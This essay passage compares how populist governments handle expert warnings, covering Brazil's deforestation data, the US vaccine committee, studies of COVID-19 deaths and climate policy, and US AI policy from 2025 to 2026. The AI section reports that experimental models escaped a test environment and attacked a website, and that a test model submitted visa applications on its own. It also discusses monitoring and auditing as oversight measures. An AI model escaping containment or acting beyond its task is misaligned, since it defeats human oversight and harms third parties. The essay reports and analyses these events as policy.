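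Experts who keep their jobs may stop speaking up, which is harder to observe than a resignation. Joana Story, Gabriela Lotta and Gustavo Tavares surveyed Brazilian civil servants and found that those who worked under bosses brought in from outside reported more abusive treatment, and that abused staff were more likely to withdraw and withhold their opinions. People who feel mistreated may also describe their own behavior differently, so the survey cannot establish what caused the withdrawal. Still, it suggests that a government can stop hearing from its experts without dismissing many of them.

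Some of the damage occurs under any government. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu studied US federal procurement from 1997 to 2019 and found that few career officials left when the presidency changed parties. But contracts ran about 8% further over budget when the officer in charge did not share the president's party. A president therefore has grounds to suspect that officials from the other party work less hard for him, but the finding also implies that alienating the staff is expensive.

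Resistance also has limits as a safeguard, because an official who quietly delays a lawful order overrules voters as well as a minister. Publishing the data on schedule, as INPE's staff did, or objecting in writing is much easier to defend, because elected leaders still make the decision and everyone can see what they knew at the time.

### Did captured institutions need democratic control?

Kennedy's department said it dismissed the vaccine committee because the members had too many ties to drug companies and because Trump could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The second reason deserves a serious answer because voters had changed the government, but for most of the presidential term, the previous government's appointees would have controlled a committee that helps decide what insurers must pay for.

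But CDC directors could always reject the committee's advice, and in 2021 Rochelle Walensky did so openly when she recommended COVID-19 boosters for workers at high risk of exposure. Kennedy's side could have done the same, keeping the advisers but overruling them and defending the decision. By replacing them, it made its own preferences look like independent advice.

The evidence that companies had captured the old vaccine committee is also weak. Kennedy claimed that 97% of its members had conflicts of interest. That figure comes from a 2009 inspector general's report, which found at least one omission on 97% of the disclosure forms filed by members of the CDC's various advisory committees. The report also found some real conflicts, but an omission on a form does not show that the member had one. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in 2025 that the share of vaccine committee members reporting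 a financial conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. At least two of Kennedy's first appointees had been paid experts for people suing vaccine makers, which is also a financial interest.

The comparison with other countries is a better argument, because sensible governments do recommend different vaccines. Denmark recommends fewer than the United States, and its children are healthy. But the administration looked for vaccines "consistently recommended in all peer countries". That standard is bound to produce a short list, because one country's refusal can remove a vaccine that every other country uses. Denmark also has less need to vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B, because it has universal health care and tests nearly all pregnant women for the virus.

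The annual survey confirmed the increase in deforestation, contradicting Bolsonaro's accusation against INPE. Wright had a more reasonable complaint, that scientists are too quick to dismiss colleagues who doubt the consensus. The usual remedy is to have doubters and defenders of the consensus work together, but Wright chose five doubters and no defenders.

The new arrangements were not easier for the public to follow, although one would expect them to be if their purpose was democratic control. Brazil's informal advisers left few records, the Climate Working Group met in private, and Kennedy's department did not publish the usual call for nominations. The final climate repeal came closest to democratic control. The EPA argued about what Congress had authorized, which judges can review and voters can dispute, and it did not need replacement scientists to make that argument.

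## Whether populist governments respond worse: the cross-national evidence

Most of the leaders described so far are well known because of how they handled a warning, so their cases cannot show whether populists handle warnings worse than other leaders. Some non-populist governments also did little about COVID-19. Sweden's government, led by the Social Democrat Stefan Löfven, imposed few restrictions in early 2020, although its public health agency favored that approach. Researchers have to compare many countries to learn whether populists do worse on average.

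### The standard test

The usual tool is a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with several things at the same time. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

outcome = a + b × populist + c × controls + error

"Populist" is 1 if a populist leads the government and 0 otherwise. The controls are other factors that might affect the outcome, such as a country's income or its share of old people. The coefficient b is the average difference in the outcome between populist-led countries and others, after allowing for the controls. If the outcome is a percentage and b is 8, it averaged 8 points higher in populist-led countries than in otherwise similar ones. A different leader might not have lowered the figure by 8 points, because countries also differ in ways that the controls miss.

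For COVID-19, the most useful outcome is excess mortality, which is the number of people who died minus the number who would have died in normal times. As a percentage, it is:

excess mortality = (observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths × 100

If 10,000 people usually die in a country in the third week of April, and 12,500 die in that week of 2020, excess mortality is 2,500 deaths, or 25%. The measure includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, and a government cannot lower it by attributing deaths to other causes.

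Excess mortality depends on the expected number of deaths, which researchers often estimate as the average of the previous five years. If deaths had already been rising by 2% a year, that average would be about 6% too low, and the country would show about 6% excess mortality even without a pandemic. Deaths in Mexico had been rising by more than 2% a year.

### Were populists slower to act?

Kavakli's *Did Populist Leaders Respond to the COVID-19 Pandemic More Slowly?* examines how quickly governments acted. *Populism and COVID-19* (Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues, 2021) covers policy, public behavior and deaths. *How populists fuel polarization and fail their response to COVID-19* (Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2022) examines whether political division explains the deaths. Meyer compares populists who played down the virus with those who took it seriously. The four studies cover different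 countries and count different governments as populist.

| Study | Sample | Who counts as populist |
|---|---|---|
| Kavakli | 94 countries, January to mid-May 2020 | 32 governments that experts' party ratings place above 7.5 out of 10 |
| Bayerlein and colleagues | 42 countries, 2020 | 11 governments, from the PopuList and from Funke and colleagues |
| Naushirvanov and colleagues | 43 countries, May 2020 to May 2021 | No cutoff; experts' rating of the leader's party |
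| Meyer | Worldwide data to July 2021 | 18 leaders, mostly from the Tony Blair Institute's list |

Kavakli classified 100 governments but analyzed only 94, because data on the control variables were missing for the rest. The study scores health measures, such as testing and contact tracing, separately from closures, such as shutting schools, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In February 2020, strongly populist governments were 7 to 10 points behind others on health measures, and in March they were about 10 points behind on closures, but they then caught up. In high-income countries, the estimated gap in health measures reached almost 30 points in February, when the average score there was only 32.

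The timing fits Kavakli's explanation that populists distrust experts. In February, most governments had little to go on except experts' projections. By late March they could see what had happened in Italy, so they didn't need to trust the experts as much to believe them. The February gap is therefore the best cross-national evidence of how populist governments respond to a warning, rather than to a disaster already under way. But Kavakli did not measure distrust, and Bocconi University's summary of the study lists Orbán and Erdoğan as apparent exceptions who reacted quickly.

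The size of the gap is also less certain than its direction. In high-income countries the raw difference was 15 points, so about half of the 30-point estimate comes from adjusting for the controls. Kavakli compared strongly populist governments with all others, including 34 that the experts placed in a milder "populist" category. Counting those 34, about two-thirds of all governments were populist to some degree. When Kavakli used the full range of ratings instead, the pattern was similar but less precise.

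### Did more people die?

Bayerlein and colleagues found that excess mortality in 2020, the percentage by which deaths exceeded the expected number, averaged 17.6% in populist-led countries and 8.2% in the others. The gap was 8.1 percentage points after they adjusted for region and week, and 7.4 points when they replaced the region adjustment with a long list of controls. In an earlier version of the study, a May 2021 working paper, they estimated the gap at about 10 points.

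These estimates are close to each other, but they rest on few countries. The 2,045 weekly observations come from 40 countries, ten of them populist-led for all or most of the year. Only Slovakia changed from one type of government to the other, so observing the same countries for 50 weeks adds little information about populism. When Bayerlein and colleagues allowed for this, the margin of error doubled, although the result remained statistically significant. The version with all the controls includes 16 fixed characteristics of each country, from trade to smoking, but missing data leave it with the equivalent of about 28 countries. With so many controls and so few countries, it can hardly separate the effect of populism from the effects of other differences between countries.

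Bayerlein and colleagues attribute the deaths to weaker policy and less careful citizens, but their evidence for this is less convincing. Populist governments scored slightly higher than others on the Oxford tracker's index of containment and health measures. Bayerlein and colleagues reasoned that some of these measures served to consolidate power, so they subtracted a score for violations of democratic standards. After this adjustment, populist governments scored 6.8 points lower than others.

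There is a fair reason to subtract violations from the policy scores, since jailing journalists does not stop a virus. But a curfew that police enforce brutally may still keep people apart. Because populist governments committed more violations on average, the subtraction lowers their scores more, whether or not their measures worked. Better evidence of weak policy is that other governments tightened their measures as the share of positive tests rose, while populist governments' measures did not follow the spread of the virus.

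The finding on behavior has a similar problem. Google's location data showed almost no difference in how much people moved around in populist-led countries and elsewhere. Bayerlein and colleagues then multiplied movement by the share of COVID-19 tests that came back positive, reasoning that going out is more reckless when the virus is common. The resulting average was 20.1 in populist-led countries and 10.3 elsewhere. But if people in two countries move around equally and one country has twice the positive rate, its people will score as twice as careless. The measure of behavior therefore depends heavily on how widespread the virus is, which it is supposed to explain. Bayerlein and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe their results as correlations.

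### Does polarization explain the deaths?

Naushirvanov and colleagues suggest another way populism could lead to deaths. If a leader describes opponents as enemies of the people, citizens may refuse to follow health advice from the other side, including advice from governors or scientists. They rate how populist each leader's party is on a scale from 0 to 1. A move from 0 to 1 was associated with 20 points more excess mortality. Few countries are at the extremes, so a more typical difference, such as that between 0.3 and 0.7, would correspond to about 8 points.

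Naushirvanov and colleagues then estimated how much of this association ran through polarization, meaning hostility between political camps, and found that almost all of it did. This shows causation only if nothing else drives both polarization and deaths, and low trust between citizens could easily do so. Polarization may also have come first, since a divided country is more likely to elect a populist. Experts rated both populism and polarization, and those who consider a country bitterly divided may also rate its leader as more populist.

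### How much the result depends on a few countries

Meyer found that populist-led countries had about 800 more COVID-19 deaths a month than comparable countries. The excess came largely from countries whose leaders had played down the virus in its first months, and these had about 2,200 more deaths a month. Populist-led countries did not differ on average in policy, because those whose leaders had played down the virus scored about 13 points lower on the Oxford tracker's index, while those whose leaders had responded seriously but illiberally scored about 6 points higher.

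Despite strict policies, countries in the illiberal group recorded about 41,000 more cases a month than others. Meyer suggests that some leaders in the group, like Modi, relaxed restrictions too early or made exceptions for their supporters. If so, an index of official rules would not capture the failure.

Meyer counted deaths rather than deaths per person. The United States has about 150 times as many people as Slovenia, and although Meyer controlled for population, very large countries can still dominate such an average. Meyer used data and code from researchers in Berlin, whose own estimate pointed in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance. Meyer thinks small differences in who counted as a populist, or in the adjustments for region and month, may explain the different result.

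A single country can matter a lot in these comparisons. In the study by Bayerlein and colleagues, average excess mortality was 9.4 percentage points higher in the ten populist-led countries with data than in the 30 others. As a rough illustration, suppose that one of the ten had excess mortality of 50%, an invented figure. Without that country, the other nine would average about 14%, and the gap would shrink to 5.8 points. If researchers instead classified the country as non-populist, the gap would be about 4.5 points.

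Bayerlein and colleagues treat Russia as non-populist, while Panizza and colleagues count it as populist. Reclassifying Russia would barely change the gap between the two groups, because its toll was more ordinary, with deaths in 2020 roughly 15% above its five-year average.

Missing data can matter more than any reclassification. India, the largest populist-led country, has no mortality data in the study by Bayerlein and colleagues, and Turkey's figures cover only Istanbul. The World Health Organization later estimated that India had about 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, a figure Modi's government disputes. Most of those deaths came after the period the study covers.

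### Politics more than policies

Panizza and colleagues compared their six populist governments with each other to see whether those that governed in a more populist way helped their citizens less. They surveyed 51 experts on how far each leader turned the pandemic into a political fight, and how far decisions depended on the leader personally instead of on procedure and evidence. Brazil and Mexico scored highest and Poland lowest. The researchers then scored each government's new welfare measures, including benefits, wage support and tax relief.

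The scores for populist governance and welfare were unrelated. Turkey and Russia, neither near the top for populist governance, did the most. Turkey banned firms from firing workers and paid up to 60% of the wages of people on shorter hours. Mexico did the least. Brazil and Poland had similar welfare scores despite being at opposite ends of the scale for populist governance.

The study is good evidence that populism does not imply a particular welfare policy, but it hardly contradicts the studies of deaths. It covers welfare rather than health, it compares populists only with each other, and six countries are too few to reveal anything but a very strong pattern. It also counts disregard for scientific evidence when judging how populist a government's conduct was. If populism affects politics more than policies, its effect on the treatment of experts should be relatively large, because that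 treatment is mostly a matter of politics.

Panizza and Sazo's comparison of Brazil and Mexico shows this in more detail. Besides fighting with his health ministers, Bolsonaro tried by decree in March 2020 to take control of restrictions from the states, until the Supreme Court ruled against him. López Obrador said politics should stay out of the pandemic and left the daily briefings to Hugo López-Gatell, an epidemiologist his government had appointed.

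López-Gatell's advice stayed close to the president's wishes. At first he opposed mass testing, masks and closing nonessential businesses. When asked whether the president might infect people on his tours, he replied that the president's force was moral and "not a force of contagion". Mexico did suspend nonessential activities at the end of March 2020, but from June the federal government only advised states on reopening, using a system of colored risk levels.

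A government can weaken expert advice either by attacking the experts or by relying on one who agrees with it. Brazil and Mexico look very different when compared by the number of health ministers dismissed, but similar when compared by their presidents' views on lockdowns. Panizza and Sazo argue that the populist style of governing did harm in both countries mainly by disrupting coordination and making compliance a matter of political loyalty.

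Brazil also shows why a country's policy score is a poor measure of its leader's response. Some governors who had been Bolsonaro's allies, such as those of Goiás and Rondônia, imposed strict measures anyway. The Oxford tracker's national scores generally reflect the strictest rules anywhere in the country, so Brazil's score includes lockdowns that its president opposed. Vaccination also succeeded in spite of him, and by November 2022 about 88% of Brazilians had received at least one dose.

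### Climate policy and emissions

Climate researchers have decades of data, so they can compare the same country under different governments, which nobody could do for the first year of a pandemic. In 2022, Ben Lockwood and Matthew Lockwood published a study of OECD members, most of them rich democracies, from 2007 to 2018. After controlling for other political and economic conditions, they found that right-wing populist parties in power had a large negative effect on climate policy.

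Studies of environmental outcomes support the same conclusion. Detlef Jahn found in 2021 that populist parties in government were associated with higher greenhouse gas emissions in European Union countries. That year, Tobias Böhmelt also linked populist government to worse environmental performance more generally.

Emissions are a much less direct measure of a government's choices than its laws. Power stations run for decades, and a recession or cheap gas can change a country's emissions faster than a new law can. American emissions were about the same in 2019 as in 2016, although Trump had spent three years weakening climate rules, partly because gas and wind were replacing coal. Emissions during his first term therefore understate his effect, because much of the effect of weaker rules would come later.

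Deforestation responds more quickly, because a farmer who expects no fine can clear land this season. Clearing in the Amazon rose under Bolsonaro and fell after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replaced him in January 2023 and restored enforcement. In the year to July 2024, it was a little over half its 2022 level. Beef prices and weather also affect clearing, but a change within Brazil after a new government took over is more persuasive evidence of a government's effect than a comparison with another country.

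Results here also depend on which leaders a study classifies as populist and whether it covers both left and right. Boris Johnson, whom Funke and colleagues list as a right-wing populist, committed Britain in 2021 to cutting emissions by 78% from 1990 levels by 2035, so a study that left him out would make right-wing populists look more hostile to climate policy. A study of only the right would miss López Obrador, a left-wing populist who made a new oil refinery at Dos Bocas one of his flagship projects. Panizza and Sazo describe the refinery as a pillar of his economic strategy against neoliberalism.

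Kavakli expects populist governments to differ most from other governments on technical and complicated issues, and expects the difference to last longer when results are hard to measure or take years to appear. This may be why the gap in climate policy has lasted for years while the gap in pandemic measures closed within months.

### Is populism the cause?

Nearly all of these leaders already held office when the pandemic began, so COVID-19 deaths did not put them in power. But corruption, inequality or distrust could have produced both a populist government and a badly handled epidemic. With climate, the outcome itself can affect who governs. A fuel tax may anger voters enough to bring a populist to power. Regions that depend on coal may vote for populists because they expect to lose from climate policy, so high emissions could be partly a cause of populist government as well as a result.

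State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is another possible explanation. The populist-led countries in the study by Bayerlein and colleagues include Brazil, Mexico and Turkey, while the others include Norway, Japan and New Zealand. The Berlin researchers whose data Meyer used found that health infrastructure and trust between people predicted COVID-19 deaths, whereas many political variables did not. Weak hospitals likely account for some of the apparent effect of populism.

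Controlling for capacity can also hide harm that populists did. If a populist government cut the number of nurses in 2019, a regression that controls for nurses will attribute the resulting deaths to the nurse shortage rather than the government. The estimated harm is probably too high without controls and could be too low with them.

Host ideology, the left- or right-wing ideology that populism is combined with, has no consistent link with how countries fared against COVID-19. Kavakli found that in mid-March 2020 strongly right-wing governments were about 20 points behind on closures in rich countries but about 20 points ahead in poorer ones. Naushirvanov and colleagues found that a governing party's position on the economy made no clear difference to excess mortality. Host ideology probably matters a great deal for climate, but most studies concern right-wing populists, so it is hard to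 tell whether populism or right-wing ideology explains their results. Comparing right-wing populists with ordinary conservatives, and left-wing populists with ordinary social democrats, would be more informative.

### Findings that hold across studies

Average mortality was higher under populist governments in three studies that classify governments differently, none of which covers deaths after the first half of 2021. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one study's list of populist governments. But the studies cover the same pandemic and many of the same countries, so they are closer to one finding measured three ways than to three separate findings. None of them establishes how many of the deaths populism caused.

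There is no similar agreement that populists had weaker policies. They were probably slower at the start, but their raw scores over 2020 as a whole were no lower than those of other governments. Populist leaders also differed from each other at least as much as they differed, on average, from other leaders. Whether a leader played down the virus in the first months predicts that country's later policy better than whether the leader was a populist.

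The best-supported finding is that right-wing populists in power weaken climate policy. An effect on emissions is plausible but harder to establish. There is too little evidence about left-wing populists to extend either claim to populists in general.

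## How populist governments have handled warnings about AI since 2025

AI is the kind of danger on which Kavakli expects populist governments to differ most from others. It is technical, and the worst outcomes experts warn about have not happened. Some warnings concern misuse, such as criminals using AI to break into a hospital's computers or design a virus. Others concern loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it.

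Donald Trump's second administration is the most important case, because American companies build most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). From January 2025 to December 2026, the administration's actions often did not match what it said about the danger of AI.

| Period | What officials said | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | The subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety | Revoked Biden's AI order and its safety-testing rules |
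| June to December 2025 | "Doomers" were spreading fear to win favorable rules | Renamed the AI Safety Institute but kept it; set out to challenge state AI laws |
| Spring 2026 | Some officials wanted to review new models; Trump feared losing ground to China | Limited access to one powerful model; shelved an order on voluntary testing |
| June 2026 | Advanced AI raised new security concerns | Signed the order, with up to 30 days of early access |
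| September 14, 2026 | The danger was a "hoax" | Left the June order and its model reviews in place |
| September 29 to December 3, 2026 | AI companies should police themselves | Signed a voluntary accord, formed a task force and agreed deadlines for hiring auditors |

### Biden's order and Vance's speech

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered that policy.

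The new order contains no claim that AI is safe or that experts exaggerate the risks. The only problem it mentions with AI systems themselves is "ideological bias". Trump had rejected one way of addressing the risks without disputing that they exist, which any new government is entitled to do.

Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit (transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities as American technological leadership, light regulation, the removal of ideological bias and growth that helps workers. He also rebuked Europe for AI rules he considered excessive (the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails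 against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025)).

Vance's dismissal of the warnings was mild, and he did not claim the dangers were invented. He treated regulation as the greater danger, warning that too much of it "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). Platformer's May 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors.

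### Sacks and the "doomers"

Trump's choice of advisers mattered more than the speech. His chief adviser on AI until March 2026 was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcast host. Sacks has blamed alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (doomers are people who expect AI to bring disaster). According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he describes it as a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials. He has also accused the network of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own benefit.

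Some of this is true. A few rich donors pay for much of the research on AI risk, and some former Biden officials have gone to work for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and warns most about them. But who pays a researcher doesn't show whether a model can break into a bank. Bolsonaro had made the same kind of accusation against the head of Brazil's space institute.

The US government employed few AI scientists, so the administration did not have to fight its own experts in public as Bolsonaro did. The main group was the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department had set up to test models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security" and that its standards would no longer limit innovators. The center still went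 on testing models, which proved useful within a year.

The Trump administration was more aggressive toward the states. In July 2025 the Senate struck a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. According to Platformer, administration officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency.

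Trump argued in the order that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. He did not discuss whether any state law made AI less dangerous, but he excluded child safety laws from the state rules he wanted Congress to override. Harm to children is the AI danger his voters are most likely to have seen for themselves.

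### How Mythos changed minds

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic gave access to the US government and about 50 companies so they could fix their systems before anyone else had such a tool. Officials who had mocked AI safety now took an interest. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. When Anthropic proposed to expand access to 120 companies, the White House objected, mainly on security grounds. In early May, Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to give the renamed center early access to their models, and the administration was discussing a formal review of new models.

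Mythos achieved what years of expert warnings had not, probably because officials could see the danger for themselves. Populist governments had similarly caught up on COVID-19 once they could see what had happened in Italy. The NSA could run the model and look at the flaws it found, so nobody had to trust a forecast. The message also came from intelligence and Treasury officials, who are much harder to portray as doomers than professors are, and the remedy restricted a handful of companies rather than the public.

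Although officials had accepted that AI could help hackers, they had not accepted the broader warning that people might lose control of it.

### The order that Trump shelved and then signed

By mid-May the administration was openly divided. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might license AI models much as it approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Several agencies also wanted to run the tests. The Commerce Department already had staff who evaluated models, but the intelligence agencies had classified information and hackers.

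The compromise was an order that would have let companies volunteer their models for testing. Trump postponed the order on May 21, when executives were already traveling to Washington for the ceremony. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to jeopardize the American lead over China. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the reversal to calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his post by then. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

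Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a secret test of how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, these provisions do not authorize compulsory licensing.

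Accounts differ on how much the delay changed. Kahn describes the shelved version as allowing up to 90 days of access, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also contrasts the signed order's 30 days with the 90 in an earlier outline. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says the same of the postponed draft. Perhaps the length of access was the only important change. Or officials had already cut the 90 days before May 21, and the phone calls did little more than delay the signing by 12 days.

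Nevertheless, the order increased oversight compared with 2025. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*) see it as continuing the voluntary testing commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, and point out that companies that refuse could find it harder to win government contracts. Days later, Trump sent the national security agencies a memo telling them to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Neither instruction makes much sense unless the models are powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands.

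### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract dispute with the administration began before Mythos. The company sold Claude to the Pentagon but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful use". Anthropic refused, and in early 2026 the administration moved to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the designation to that refusal.

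The Pentagon had a fair point that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and commanders do not want to consult a supplier's terms of service during an operation. But a customer who dislikes a contract can buy from someone else, whereas the designation also threatened to cost Anthropic business with other military contractors. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked it, finding that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for publicizing the dispute. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different law.

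There is decent evidence that the government retaliated against Anthropic, but mainly for its refusal and its public criticism, not for warning that AI is dangerous. These motives are hard to separate, because one of Anthropic's reasons for its ban on autonomous weapons was that today's models are too unreliable to control them. Officials also had older grievances, and Sacks had accused the company of fearmongering months earlier.

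The treatment of Mythos is harder to interpret. The White House kept Anthropic from widening access but did not scrutinize OpenAI as closely, even though GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. The White House may have held a grudge against Anthropic, or it may have been stricter because Mythos came first and was somewhat stronger. Some officials were phasing Anthropic's models out of the government while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies, which looks more like confusion than planned revenge.

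### The "Hoax Buster" posts

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. This was closer to what the loss-of-control warnings had described than any earlier incident. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him, as did Musk, who had helped stop the order in May.

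Trump replied on September 14 with six posts. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him denying that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" and calling the fear "even wilder" than the Russia investigation and the "Global Warming Scam". He called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports him saying that the one guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

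Trump used at least three of the five types of dismissal that he and Bolsonaro had used before. He said that the danger was invented, the remedy would ruin the industry, and a foreign rival would gain. His posts also dramatized the warning rather than the danger. They contain much of what Moffitt describes: a threat to the nation, a list of culprits, and a strong leader as the solution. But Lasco's account of medical populism fits the posts better because it also covers denial.

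Trump rejected a version of the warning that was easier to dismiss than Amodei's. Amodei had written about software agents and the internet, and laughing at marching robots does not address whether agents can break into computers, which they had already done. In the same posts, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, though there would have been little to stop if the danger was a hoax.

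The president's posts did not end any of the oversight that had grown since the spring. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported in October that the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Although the posts gave no sign of it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, were wary of anything that might slow the companies down or protect the largest ones from competition.

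### The accord and the task force

Fifteen days after the posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do, including whether they break into systems in unintended ways, during training and use. A separate internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everything.

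This was a considerable change for Trump, who had just called the danger a hoax, because the first layer deals directly with models that escape their makers' control. The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" but said that AI companies should police themselves. Vance also preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

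Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House (2026), *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*) and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for something that would far surpass people at almost everything, and many of their gravest warnings are about that. The government's term also covers ordinary AI, such as spam filters. This makes the warnings harder to state clearly, though Trump may simply have liked the sound of the new name.

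On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Its members include Vance, Bessent, Sacks and the defense secretary (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027.

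None of the four leaders is a scientist. The chair, Jay Clayton, who is the director of national intelligence, and one vice chair, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, are lawyers. Of the other two vice chairs, Scott Kupor comes from venture capital and Michael is a former Uber executive. They could still run a good inquiry if they listened to people who know how the models work, and they did ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But Sacks, who has called the warnings fearmongering, joined the president's council of science advisers after leaving his AI post, so he will help to assess those warnings if the council writes the report.

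The task force has been stricter with companies than the talk of self-policing suggests. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems early. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

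On December 3 the White House published dates for the accord's promises. By December 31 each of the six companies is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every December deadline by hiring people and publishing a plan, without making any model safer.

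The government now learns much more about new models and what goes wrong with them than it did in January 2025, but it has no general legal power to demand a test or stop a release. It relies instead on contracts, export rules, public pressure and the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president. According to ABC News, it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models. These methods give officials plenty of influence over companies, but the companies cannot easily predict how officials will use it.

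### How good are the administration's arguments?

The argument about China deserves to be taken seriously. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies may catch up, and a government that cares less about safety might then build the most powerful systems. Altman himself said pacing would need the government's help with international coordination. Review periods can also be a bigger burden than they seem. If a company released a model every three months, for example, each model would be under a 90-day review until the next one was ready.

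However, the company can keep training its next model while a review delays the release of the current one. Rivalry is also a reason for some precautions, because a model that can break into American networks is worth stealing. China's leaders also seem worried about AI. The day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security warned that AI endangered the country's security and named Mythos as an example. His warning does not prove that China would agree to slow down.

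Kupor also argues that laws based on a "static set of knowledge" would soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. The events of 2026 partly support him. The June order addressed one danger, people using models to hack, and a month later OpenAI's models hacked a company without anyone asking them to. A detailed law passed in May would probably have had the same gap. This is a good argument against rigid rules, but a weak reason to have no rules at all, because lawmakers can let an agency set and revise the thresholds, much as Trump left the definition of a covered model to the NSA.

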